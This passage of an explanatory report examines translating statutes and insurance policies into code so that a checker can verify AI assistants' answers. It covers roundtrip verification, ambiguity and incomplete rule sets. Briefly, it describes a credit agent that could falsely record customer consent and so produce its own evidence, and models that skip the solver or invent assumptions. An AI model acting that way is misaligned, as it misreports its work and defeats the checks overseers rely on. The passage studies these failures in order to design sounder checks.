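| Model | Working out the return directly | Code, first attempt | Code, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 52.5% | 95% |
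| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 17.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably used about 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the code, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the gap is still large. Even with web search, GPT-6 worked out only 66% of the returns correctly when it answered directly. Writing code improved results here, whereas on the Chubb policy, writing code without guidance made most models worse.

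Debugging can also make code worse. GPT-6 translated the previous year's forms perfectly on its first attempt, but debugging the whole program then lowered its score to 86.3%.

One mistranslated rule can make many results wrong. On those older forms, after one kind of repair, GPT-5.5 got 91.4% of the boxes right but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that calculates the refund. Every injury claim similarly depends on the insurer's definition of "accident", so an error there could affect many claims.

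The code with perfect scores could still contain errors, because the test returns used only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths a program takes depending on the facts. To check further, Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes from the code by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI agent compare each one with a human-written reference for every possible input. The agent proved that 43 were equivalent to the reference. For each of the other seven, it found an input where the results differed. Six of these differences were due to the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the human programmers had mistakenly used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

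Tax forms are easier to translate than most contracts because officials have already broken the law into numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers and settled many questions of interpretation. The results suggest that a strong model can encode a fee schedule or a benefit table very well, but they are weaker evidence that it can do the same for forty pages of policy wording.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) used US tax statutes, but its models translated only the facts of each case into Prolog, not the rules. GPT-4o, which answered only about 10% of the numerical questions correctly by itself, gained the most from using the solver. GPT-5.1, which answered 82% correctly by itself, and Gemini 3 Pro gained just 1 to 5%. As models improve, the solver may add less accuracy for a firm that already has good rules, but it still produces a result that an auditor can trace.

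### Who wrote the answer key?

The person who encodes a law often also writes the expected test answers. If that person has misread the law, the code and the answers contain the same mistake, so the code still passes the test.

In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) avoided this problem by using records from Korea. Korean law gives advantages to small and medium-sized firms, and a bank may need to know whether a borrower qualifies as one when it prices a loan. Listed companies state whether they qualify in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 records to compare with the encoded rules.

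Bae's own encoding at first agreed with 83 to 86% of the records. Adding one transitional provision raised this to 89 to 90%. The provision let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits that began in 2015. It appears in the notes at the end of the decree, so a programmer or model that reads only the main text will miss it. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from companies that reported their status wrongly rather than from errors in the code.

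Dates caused most of the hidden errors in FormaFin's loan covenants as well. Insurers have reason to look for date errors, because existing customers often keep their old terms for a while after the insurer changes a policy.

### Translating there and back

A new contract has no answer key and no past decisions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a test that needs neither:

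1. A model translates the rule into logic.
2. It translates the logic back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates this English into logic again.
4. A solver looks for any situation in which the two logical versions disagree.

If the two versions disagree, a model decides which step went wrong and repairs it, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. The table gives the share of rules for which the two versions agreed.

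| | Traffic, before repair | Traffic, after repair | Wildlife, before repair | Wildlife, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with Claude finding the faulty step | 61.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% | 94.7% |

Some rules still failed after every kind of repair, including rules with nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions that suspend a duty, and limits that depend on another fact. All three are very common in insurance policies. Other rules failed because the fixed vocabulary had no word for something they mentioned.

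Agreement between the two logical versions is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because only the first step uses the original rule. Suppose a policy has a 31-day waiting period and the first translation changes it to 13 days. The English version and the second logical version will repeat the error, and the solver will confirm that the two logical versions match. The check will also miss a condition dropped in the first translation. The method also translates each rule separately, so it can miss a definition or exception in another section.

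Disagreement may come from the later steps even when the first translation is correct. In the traffic test, Claude identified the first translation as the source in only a quarter of its diagnoses.

In a small human check consistent with these results, one of the researchers read 25 translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors. Most of the translations that failed were therefore fine, and with so few rules, the higher error rate among them could be due to chance.

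Comparing the original rule with the English version from step 2 can catch some errors that the roundtrip misses, because the roundtrip does not check its results against the original text. Software that made this comparison found a serious mismatch in 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed. The software is a general language tool and sometimes misjudges legal wording.

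### Ordering translations from strict to loose

A firm can also ask for several translations and compare them, as FormaFin did with two models. If the translations differ, the firm could take a majority vote, but the most common reading may be wrong. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), by Acar and Goldweber of AWS, uses a solver to arrange the translations in an entailment graph, showing which are stricter than others.

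Take an invented bank rule, "Refunds need a manager's approval", and three translations of it:

- A: every refund has a manager's approval and a receipt;
- B: every refund has a manager's approval;
- C: every refund has some employee's approval.

A is stricter than B, and B is stricter than C. The search starts with A and checks whether it can safely move to something looser. The solver finds what B allows but A forbids: a refund with a manager's approval but no receipt. A language model then judges whether such a refund obeys the original rule. It does, so the search moves to B. Moving to C would add refunds that only a junior employee had approved. These break the rule, so the search stops and returns B.

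The model only has to judge the difference between two translations, which is easier than judging a whole formula. Acar and Goldweber proved that the result is never too loose if the model never accepts a step it should reject.

The researchers tested the method on 64 safety rules for cloud computing. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent, so the choice between them didn't matter. For the other 20, an expert found that the entailment graph never selected a translation that was too loose, although two of its choices were stricter than necessary. A majority vote selected a translation that was too loose in five cases. When the researchers removed the graph and asked the same model about each translation as a whole, it also chose badly in five cases and rejected every translation in another six.

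A larger test of 152 statements found errors in the graph's choices too. In three cases, the model had accepted a step that it should have rejected. In ten more, every available translation was too loose, and the software didn't detect this because it treats the strictest translations as safe. The true number of errors may be higher, because people inspected only the cases flagged by the same language model that wrote the translations and judged the steps.

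The graph also can't reveal a misreading that all the translations share, so the 44 cases of full agreement could hide errors.

Insurers would also need to guard against translations that are too strict. When a rule governs what an agent may do, such a translation merely blocks some acceptable actions. But if the code for a policy's coverage recognises too few valid claims, the checker will approve an AI assistant's answer that wrongly tells a customer, "You're not covered." Acar and Goldweber's method can start its search from either strict or loose translations, and an insurer would probably need to do both.

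### What experts catch and miss

Expert corrections can improve a rule set. In *ATA*, Peer and Stabinger (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate an insurer's terms and conditions into logic and used the result to decide claims. Without human help, the system did about as well as leading models that read the terms and decided directly. After experts corrected the logic, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 10 percentage points. The experts could fix one rule without disturbing the others, which is difficult with a long prompt.

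Definitions need checking because a policy may say that cousins don't count as relatives, and a model that relies on the everyday meaning of "relative" will get those claims wrong. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that five models working on clauses from real contracts added assumptions that weren't in the text and sometimes gave plausible answers without running the solver. Added assumptions are easy to overlook because they often seem reasonable to the reader.

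Experts can miss errors in a model's translations. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a January 2024 version of ChatGPT on translating only four legal statements. The author checked the results personally but did not notice three of the failures until writing the paper. An insurer's expert may have to review hundreds of rules, and many of the worst errors are omitted conditions, which the expert won't see on the page.

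Concrete cases can make translated code easier to review. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models translated ten provisions of EU law, including the one on unfair contract terms. A solver searched for combinations of facts on which two translations gave different results, and a language model turned some of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge. Even translations with very similar structure gave different results in many cases, so a reviewer who compared only the structure of the code would miss these differences.

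This method can't find an error that all the models make, and it can compare two translations only down to the level of detail they share. But a lawyer can decide whether a particular customer should get a refund without reading any code. Some of the disagreements matched disputes in the legal literature, and in those cases the lawyer's answer would depend on which side they took.

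## What can a check do when the rule is ambiguous?

When two translations of a rule conflict, one of them is usually wrong. But lawyers disagree about what some provisions mean, and in those cases both translations may be defensible. A solver can't settle that kind of dispute, because it can only compute what follows from a rule after someone has chosen an interpretation.

### Three ways a rule can be unclear

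A sentence can have two grammatical readings. Suppose an accident policy excludes injuries from "motor racing or climbing as a professional". The words "as a professional" may apply to both activities or only to climbing. In code, the difference is the position of one pair of brackets:

- `motorRacing or (climbing and professional)`
- `(motorRacing or climbing) and professional`

An amateur who crashes in a motor race is not covered under the upper line but is covered under the lower one. Longer provisions can have many more readings. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, cite a count of 48 readings for a two-sentence provision, although some were more plausible than others.

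A word can also lack a sharp boundary, even in a sentence with only one grammatical reading. Lawyers call such words open-textured terms. The FCA, for example, requires firms' communications to be "fair, clear and not misleading". If an insurer's assistant writes that claims "usually" take a week, and 60% of them do, two sensible people could disagree about whether that is misleading. "Suitable" advice and "reasonable" care raise the same difficulty.

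Some rules set an outcome instead of a condition, and the FCA's Consumer Duty is the main British example. MacNeil and colleagues describe it as a shift of emphasis from what firms do to what happens to consumers, so firms have to monitor results and hold data that demonstrates them. An assistant's explanation of how to cancel a policy might be fully accurate and still lead to a bad outcome if most customers misunderstand it and keep paying for insurance they don't need. Detecting this requires data on what many customers did afterwards, which a checker that reads one reply before release doesn't have.

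### Why lawmakers can't remove the doubt

The standard account of open texture comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Deduction can't decide a case in the penumbra, because the doubt is about whether the word "vehicle" fits the facts, so someone has to "take the responsibility of deciding".

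A checker decides whether a vague term applies when its translation step sets a variable such as `isVehicle` to true or false. The solver runs only afterwards, so its exactness can't prevent errors in that decision.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, explains why better drafting can't cure this ambiguity. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but may never have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. Hart objected that applying a rigid definition of "vehicle" forever would settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

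But he didn't think every question should stay open. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and legal systems balance the two needs in different ways. A legislature may require a "fair rate" and leave an agency to specify what that means for each industry. Or it may require "reasonable care" and leave people to use their own judgement, though they may learn only from a court that they were wrong. A firm that encodes "reasonable" takes the same risk for every customer at once.

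The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even Hart's plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a working military truck used as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the park rule should keep it out. Similarly, in insurance, a darts professional who trips on the way to the board has arguably had an accident in professional sport, but an insurer that excludes professional sport was probably thinking of tackles and falls. If Fuller was right, a firm can't find all its unclear cases by searching the text for vague words.

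### Three coders and one copyright act

Australian researchers tested how closely competent people agree when they encode the same law. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants each spent up to 7.5 hours turning four sections of Australia's Copyright Act into code, without talking to one another. These sections allow certain uses of other people's work for purposes such as research, parody or news reporting. In the second week, the three met for two hours to agree on key terms and then separately encoded three other sections.

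Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, compared the results for each pair of coders by dividing the number of shared items by the average number the two had written. They repeated the comparison after cleaning the code, which meant standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
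|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The zero agreement on rules comes from comparing how the coders wrote the rules, not the results the rules give. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" and another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", the two versions count as different even though they always give the same result. The coders also split the text into different levels of detail. In the first week they wrote similar numbers of rules (68, 59 and 70), but one used 47 terms and another 106.

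The coders shared more terms in the second week partly because they were working from a list they had just agreed on. With three people and different sections each week, the experiment can't show how often lawyers in general would disagree. A better test would run all three versions on the same cases and count how often the results differed.

Some of the differences did concern the law itself. The Act lists matters that "shall" count in deciding whether using a work for research or study is fair. One of the three coders recorded these as plain facts instead of obligations. One also treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Code with either error can still run perfectly. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* for two separate checks,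 one on whether the code is technically correct and one on whether it matches the meaning of the statute.

### "Reasonable" and "likely" in a financial statute

Burdon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the copyright project, then encoded a 2019 Australian financial law. The law requires the issuer of a financial product to describe its target market, the customers it is meant for. The description must make it "reasonable to conclude" that a buyer is likely to be in that market, and that the product is likely to be consistent with the buyer's likely objectives, financial situation and needs.

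The coders could encode this by making "reasonable to conclude" a variable that is either true or false. The code mirrored the statute but was of little use to a firm, which needs to know when it may set the variable to true. The definition of "target market" didn't help either, because it refers to another section that relies on the term's ordinary meaning.

The regulator gives more concrete guidance, telling issuers to describe the target market with "objective, tangible parameters" and "sufficient granularity", phrases that do not appear in the provision. But under Australian case law, such guidance has no legal effect. If a firm encodes it as binding, the rule set is stricter than the law, but if the firm omits it, the check doesn't reflect how the regulator is likely to judge the firm. The firm could encode both the provision and the guidance and label them differently, so that an employee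 can see whether a blocked answer conflicts with the law or only with the guidance.

### What does "professional" mean?

The hospital policy in the earlier example excludes injuries from professional sport. Suppose a policyholder works as an electrician and plays football on Saturdays for a club that pays him $75 a match. He breaks his leg in a match, spends three nights in hospital, and asks the insurer's AI assistant what he will receive.

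The policy doesn't define "professional". The word could mean that someone pays the player, or that playing is the player's main job. At $200 a night, these are the benefits for three footballers with the same injury:

| Meaning of "professional" | Unpaid amateur | Electrician | Full-time player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives payment | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Main job | $600 | $600 | $0 |

The ambiguity affects only the electrician, so the insurer can automate the other two cases whatever it decides about him.

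### Choosing one reading

The simplest response is to choose a reading, encode it and record who made the choice. Burdon and colleagues did this. Their coders kept a table of provisions that they couldn't encode without interpretation, and the academics helped them collect material that might clarify each one. Realta Logic, which funded the project, then chose the reading for the coders to encode, based largely on the regulator's guidance and its own experience of what businesses need.

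Encoding one reading of the rule treats all customers alike and needs no human help once the rule is in place. But if the insurer encodes "receives payment", the checker will approve the answer "You'll receive nothing" for the electrician and every other part-time player. That reading saves the insurer money, which is a good reason to record who chose it and why.

Contract law makes that reading risky. Courts in many countries interpret an unclear insurance term in the policyholder's favour, because the insurer wrote it. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar rule for consumer contracts generally. If a term could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. An insurer that finds both meanings of "professional" plausible should therefore expect to owe the electrician $600.

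The rule helps him only if real doubt remains after a court reads the term in context. If the policy said that "professional" means "receiving any payment", he would probably lose. A firm also can't rely on the rule to interpret public regulation, which it didn't write. For new policies, the insurer can avoid the problem by stating the meaning it wants, for example "sport that provides more than half of your income".

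### Encoding several readings

Sometimes nobody can justify choosing one reading of a rule over another. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a sentence doesn't always correspond to one formal concept. When a rule has two defensible readings, the insurer can encode both and release only the AI answers that are correct under both.

This takes one extra variable, which might be called `paymentIsEnough`:

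- if `paymentIsEnough` is true, a sport is professional when the player receives payment;
- if `paymentIsEnough` is false, a sport is professional when it is the player's main job.

Nobody sets this variable, so the solver has to check both values. It returns Valid for $600 to the amateur and for $0 to the full-time player, since those answers are correct under both values. For the electrician, it returns Satisfiable for both $600 and $0, and the checker approves neither. Ten ambiguous terms with two readings each would give 1,024 combinations, but the insurer wouldn't need a separate rule set for each, because the solver can check them all in one query.

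The drawback is that the check blocks more answers, including some that a court would consider right. An insurer could block fewer by applying the contract rule to the check. The check would approve "you're covered" if any plausible reading supports it, and "you're not covered" only if every plausible reading does. The electrician would then hear that he will receive $600. The insurer would pay some claims that it might have defeated in court, but it would rarely turn away a customer who had a right to the money.

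The method also depends on someone having thought of every reading. "Professional sport" might instead mean any match in a professional league. An unpaid trainee who played in one would then have no cover, and neither of the encoded readings would reveal that.

### Letting a person set the value

Another option is to encode everything except the vague term. The coders in the copyright experiment used an asterisk to mark terms that needed human interpretation. In the hospital policy, the variable `professionalSport` could be marked this way. A claims handler would decide whether it is true for the electrician, and the solver would then apply the age limit and calculate the benefit.

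This keeps the human decision small and visible, but someone has to make it for each affected claim before the assistant can answer. Two handlers may also decide differently, as the coders did, unless the insurer gives them guidance.

The insurer should ask the customer for facts that he knows, with questions such as "Did anyone pay you to play?" and "Is football your main job?" If it asks "Was this professional sport?", he has to interpret the contract himself, and he may not realise that his answer decides his claim.

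### Letting a language model judge the term

A language model could set the variable instead. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written rule into a program that uses both small language models and ordinary code. The models answer narrow questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. The code selects the text for each question, does any counting, and combines the answers into a verdict.

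In one of their tests, a customer support assistant should pass a chat to a person if the customer has raised the same unresolved issue at least three times. A language model is suited to judging whether two messages raise the same issue, and code can count the repeats without error. In the electrician's case, code could read the number of nights from the claim file, a model could judge whether the match was professional sport, and code could then apply the exclusion.

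A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, builds the program in advance. It starts with the whole rule as a single question and tests it on human-labelled examples. It then rewords or splits the questions that cause errors. It also writes cases in which the program may depart from the rule, and a "teacher" model that has the rule's full text labels them. This process repeats for up to eight rounds.

| Task | Small model asked directly | Small model with SCOPE | GPT-5.5 asked directly, with extended reasoning |
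|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing an automated critic of coaching messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Deciding whether a support chat needs a person | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Checking an AI agent's research plan | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Finding which parts of a financial dashboard a user means | 38% | 78% | 82% |

The last row measures the overlap between the selected parts and the right ones, and the other rows measure accuracy. SCOPE made the small model, GPT-5.4 nano, far more accurate, but it still scored below GPT-5.5. Some larger open-weight models came closer to GPT-5.5 when they ran the same programs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat it on two of the four tasks.

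The programs were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in 37% of cases. Two open-weight models running SCOPE's program did so in only 5 to 7%. This matters to an insurer because two customers with the same injury should get the same answer.

But none of these tasks involved a legal or insurance term, and a program can be consistently wrong. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that its correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the rule. If the teacher takes "professional" to mean "receives payment", the program will probably do the same, and the insurer will have adopted a reading that no employee chose.

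The training method may also work least well on borderline cases. An invented case enters the training set only if the teacher gives it the label that its creator intended. If they disagree about a part-time footballer, for example, the program can't learn from that case. Even if they agree, that is weak evidence that the label is correct, because both roles use Claude Opus 4.8. An insurer could improve on this by having claims experts label the borderline cases.

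### Referring the case to staff

The checker can also hold back the draft and pass the whole question to an employee. The assistant then tells the electrician that a colleague will confirm whether the exclusion applies. He has to wait, and the insurer has to pay for the employee's time, but the insurer avoids making a promise or a refusal that it might have to withdraw.

The employee still has to decide what "professional" means. Hart compared deciding a doubtful case to adding it to a line of earlier cases that it resembles in relevant ways. A claims team can build such a line by recording its decisions and reasons. After enough similar claims, the insurer may be able to encode the answer for players who earn a small amount per match and keep referring harder claims to an employee.

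A checker can refer a case only if something marks it as unclear. ARc won't return TranslationAmbiguous if all three models record "$75 a match" as professional sport. It will instead return Invalid for an answer of $600.

An ambiguous verdict may come from the rule set itself, for example from two variables with overlapping meanings. An and colleagues found that in such cases, revising the rule set works better than rewriting the answer. Rewriting turned only 24.6% of the ambiguous answers into Valid ones within five rounds.

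### Does encoding expose ambiguity or hide it?

Supporters of encoding argue that it reveals unclear wording before that wording harms a customer. An and colleagues' work on Ryanair's refund terms supports this argument. Under the terms, a passenger may be entitled to a refund if the flight departs at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes someone who waited and then flew. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. A reader could overlook both gaps, but a programmer encoding the terms has to decide how the code should handle them.

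Software can help find such gaps. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents a tool that exposes an ambiguous requirement by producing several encodings of it that aren't equivalent. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) also compares the meaning of different translations. The paper examines existing datasets for testing translation into logic and removes 48.43% of the data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. If even test datasets contain that much unclear material, an insurer should expect to find some in its own policies.

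Critics reply that encoding can make an open question look settled, when only a court has the authority to settle it. Australian courts don't give advance rulings on what a statute means, so a firm there can't ask a court to approve its reading before writing the code. Some early projects paid little attention to the problem. Burdon and colleagues note that the researchers who encoded the British Nationality Act in 1986 reported "little difficulty" in resolving its ambiguities.

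Writing a misread rule into code can do great harm because the software applies the mistake to everyone. Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. Legal errors in the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and led to a class action settlement of more than A$1.8 billion.

An interpretation of a rule can also go out of date quickly. In October 2024, the English Court of Appeal held that car dealers who arrange loans may owe their customers a duty of loyalty, and that those who do must fully disclose any commission from the lender. MacNeil and colleagues cite an estimate that the ruling could cost UK banks £23 billion. In August 2025, the Supreme Court rejected that duty, although it upheld one customer's claim on other grounds. A lender that had encoded the Court of Appeal's interpretation would have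 had to change it ten months later.

The critics are right that code can't give a reading legal authority. But a lender or insurer can't avoid interpreting the rule by encoding nothing, because its assistant still has to answer the electrician. The language model's answer will then rely on some meaning of "professional", and its answer to the next customer may rely on a different one. An encoded reading stays the same until someone changes it. If the insurer also records the rules behind each answer, it can find the customers it misinformed when a court rejects its reading.

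This defence works for terms like "professional sport", which have a few plausible meanings. It is much weaker for the Consumer Duty. A firm could encode conditions that tend to produce good outcomes, such as stating every fee and keeping replies short, but a reply can meet all of them and still leave customers worse off.

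## What escapes a check whose rules are incomplete?

An answer that follows from the encoded rules can still break a rule that nobody encoded. How often this happens depends on how much of the applicable law the rule set contains and on what the firm does with statements its rules can't express.

### A rule that nobody encoded

The California car insurer's manual in AWS's demonstration excludes new customers with three or more accidents, "regardless of fault". Suppose other drivers have hit a woman's car three times in three years, but she has never caused an accident or broken a traffic law. A rule set that reproduced the manual perfectly would confirm an AI's answer that the company can't insure her.

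But California law generally requires car insurers to sell a discounted policy to anyone who meets the state's definition of a good driver, which counts only accidents where the driver was at fault. The refusal would probably be unlawful. The solver can't detect the conflict because the state's rule is in the Insurance Code and the firm uploaded only the manual.

The demonstration also includes an instruction that a customer who breaks no rule is acceptable. Without it, no rule would prove that a customer is acceptable, and the checker would hold back every acceptance. But the instruction also means that if ARc missed a rule in the manual, such as the ban on cars that deliver pizzas, it would accept a customer who broke only that rule.

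### A detail with no variable

The same manual requires a physician's report from drivers aged 75 or over. Suppose a 78-year-old writes, "I have the physician's report, although I filled it in myself. Can you insure me?" If the rule set has a variable for whether the report exists but none for who completed it, the check can mark the answer "Yes" as Valid.

AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives a similar example of a student with a fake doctor's note. ARc may list the word "fake" among the text it couldn't translate, but AWS doesn't promise it will.

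A fixed vocabulary helps models write usable rules, as Kant and colleagues found, but it also limits which facts those rules can use. Their prompt for the Stanford health plan allowed only the listed claim facts, so a circumstance missing from the list couldn't affect any decision.

### A record that the agent wrote itself

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a rule that a working credit agent must not set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A check can read this field, but the agent fills it in, so an agent that wrongly records consent also creates the evidence that the customer gave it.

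Rhodes proposes accepting a check only if it reads records that the agent can't change, such as a signature held in a separate system, and gives the same result when the record is reworded. Rhodes tried this on 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules. Four language models had unanimously classified 41 of them as conditions that code could settle, and 7 of those classifications were wrong. The stricter test accepted only 20 conditions and was wrong about 3. The error rate fell only from 17% to 15%, while the number of accepted conditions roughly halved.

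### True sentences that mislead

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the specific main reasons, at least on request. Suppose a lender turns down a woman mainly because her debts are too high, and partly because her credit history is short. The lender's AI assistant writes, "Your short credit history counted against you." That is true but leaves out the main reason, so she may wait two years for a longer history, leave her debts as they are, and be refused again.

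A Valid verdict can't reveal this omission. If the rules and facts entail that both reasons counted, they also entail that the short history counted. More generally, deleting a claim from a Valid answer leaves the rest Valid.

Deleting a condition that the claim depends on, by contrast, lowers the verdict to Satisfiable. ARc can therefore catch an omission that leaves a claim in doubt, but not one that leaves the claim true but misinforms the customer.

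The lender could add a separate test for required content. Its credit system records the main reasons for each refusal, and ordinary code can check that the letter lists them all. That test would still pass a letter in which the main reason was hard to find among a page of accurate detail.

### Acceptable trades that add up to bad advice

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a US broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommendations, taken together, is in the customer's interest, even if each one is acceptable by itself.

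Suppose a broker's rule set caps the cost of any recommended trade at 1% of the account. Over a year, the broker's AI assistant recommends 25 trades to a customer with $50,000, and each costs her $400, or 0.8%. All 25 pass, but together they cost $10,000, so her investments have to earn about 20% before she makes any money.

A checker that evaluates each recommendation separately can't add up the costs. The broker could fix this by storing a running total and encoding an annual limit, much as LeanGuard keeps a log of earlier events. But the series of recommendations could also be unsuitable because the customer needs the money for a house in December, which she mentioned in March. The checker would miss that unless the rule set had a variable for her plans and the software saved her remark for later checks.

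### Release, block or refer?

Many answers contain text that matches no variable in the rules. If ARc can't translate any of an answer, AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* suggests sending it unchecked or using other filters. Sending it unchecked is sensible for "Have a nice day" but risky for "Your premium won't go up after this claim."

A firm can release such answers, block them or refer them to an employee. To compare these choices, take 1,000 answers and assume that:

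- the checker can fully test 700 answers, and makes no mistakes on them;
- the other 300 contain at least one statement that it can't test;
- 5% of the answers in each group are wrong, and the errors in the 300 are all in the untested statements;
- employees catch 80% of the wrong answers they review and approve all the right ones;
- each review costs 80 cents, as in AWS's comparison with human reviewers.

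The checker stops the 35 wrong answers among the 700. The table shows what happens to the other 300, of which 15 are wrong.

| | Release | Block | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers sent | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 285 | 0 |
| Employee reviews | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $0 | $240 |

Referral costs $20 for each wrong answer it stops. Unusual questions are more likely to fall outside the rules, and a model may well get more of them wrong. If 10% of the 300 answers were wrong, releasing them all would let 30 errors through, and referring them would cost $10 for each error stopped.

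The firm also doesn't have to treat all 300 answers alike. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes software that scores written clauses for compliance, passes the high scores, fails the low ones and sends those in between to a person. The firm can adjust the cutoffs. An insurer could similarly release answers in which only a greeting is untested, and send a person any answer with an untested statement about money, dates or rights. If 200 of the 300 answers contained no untested statements other than greetings, reviewing the other 100 would cost $80 and still stop 12 errors.

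Sometimes this choice is the software's default. AWS's sample code ranks untranslated text as less serious than a Valid finding, so it rates an answer with one proven claim and one untested claim as "valid". A firm can also skip the check by accident. With two of the three ways of calling ARc, the firm's software has to mark the text for checking. If it doesn't, ARc checks nothing, but the request still succeeds without an error message. The usage count is then zero, so the firm's software should hold back any answer with that count.

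### How much of a regulation can be encoded?

In Rhodes, a human annotator who had not seen any model's classifications judged that a fixed procedure could settle 20 of 53 FINRA rules (38%). A language model classified 153 of 231 smaller conditions (66%), taken from FINRA guidance and the EU's AI Act, as computable.

The estimates differ partly because one rule can contain several conditions. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, so code can check only one of the two conditions and can't settle the whole rule. If each condition had an independent 66% chance of being computable, code could fully settle 44% of rules with two conditions and 29% of rules with three. The annotator's 38% falls between these figures, but that may be a coincidence because the texts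 and the labellers differed.

The share of conditions counted as computable also depends on who or what classifies them. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions as computable, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. Both models date from 2024, and results from newer models may differ less. Still, a vendor that claims to have encoded "90% of the computable rules" should explain who or what decided which rules were computable.

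*Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of Chinese financial rules, divides 361 regulations for companies on the Beijing Stock Exchange into 1,159 units and includes 307 coding tasks. The ratio of tasks to units, 26%, is not the share of units that can be encoded, because the researchers left out extremely ambiguous rules at the start and chose units that suited computation. They then built the tasks from 68 patterns, varying the numbers to imitate amendments.

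### Keeping the rules up to date

A complete rule set becomes incomplete when the law changes. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Register, which publishes US federal rules and related documents, now runs to more than 100,000 pages a year. Few of those pages will concern any one bank, but the bank also has to follow state law and its own contracts.

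Tracking even one legal definition over time takes a lot of work. To work out which Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized on a given date, Bae collected 39 versions of the relevant act and 45 of the decree that implements it. Deciding whether a company qualified requires at least five provisions from the act, the decree, its annexes and its transitional notes.

The harm from an outdated rule varies. In Bae's test on 2,000 invented US tax returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of them. But when Bae applied Korea's 2025 size limits to companies from 2015 to 2023, only 3.5% of the size decisions changed. Almost every taxpayer's bill depends on amounts that change each year, whereas a new size limit affects only companies near it.

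A firm therefore needs start and end dates for every encoded rule, including expired rules that still apply to older contracts. A translation can easily omit a start date, as FormaFin's errors showed.

Rules also refer to one another. Li and colleagues found 864 links among their 1,159 units. Most were simple references, but in 37% of the links, one unit applied only if another did, or complying with one required satisfying another. Amending one rule can therefore change the effect of another whose wording stays the same.

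Rules also vary by location, especially in US insurance, which is regulated mainly by the states. In California, buyers aged 60 or older have 30 days to return a new life insurance policy for a refund. New York lets the insurer set a period as short as 10 days, with longer minimums in some cases. A checker that applied a single 10-day rule would wrongly approve the answer that a 65-year-old Californian is too late to return her policy on day 15.

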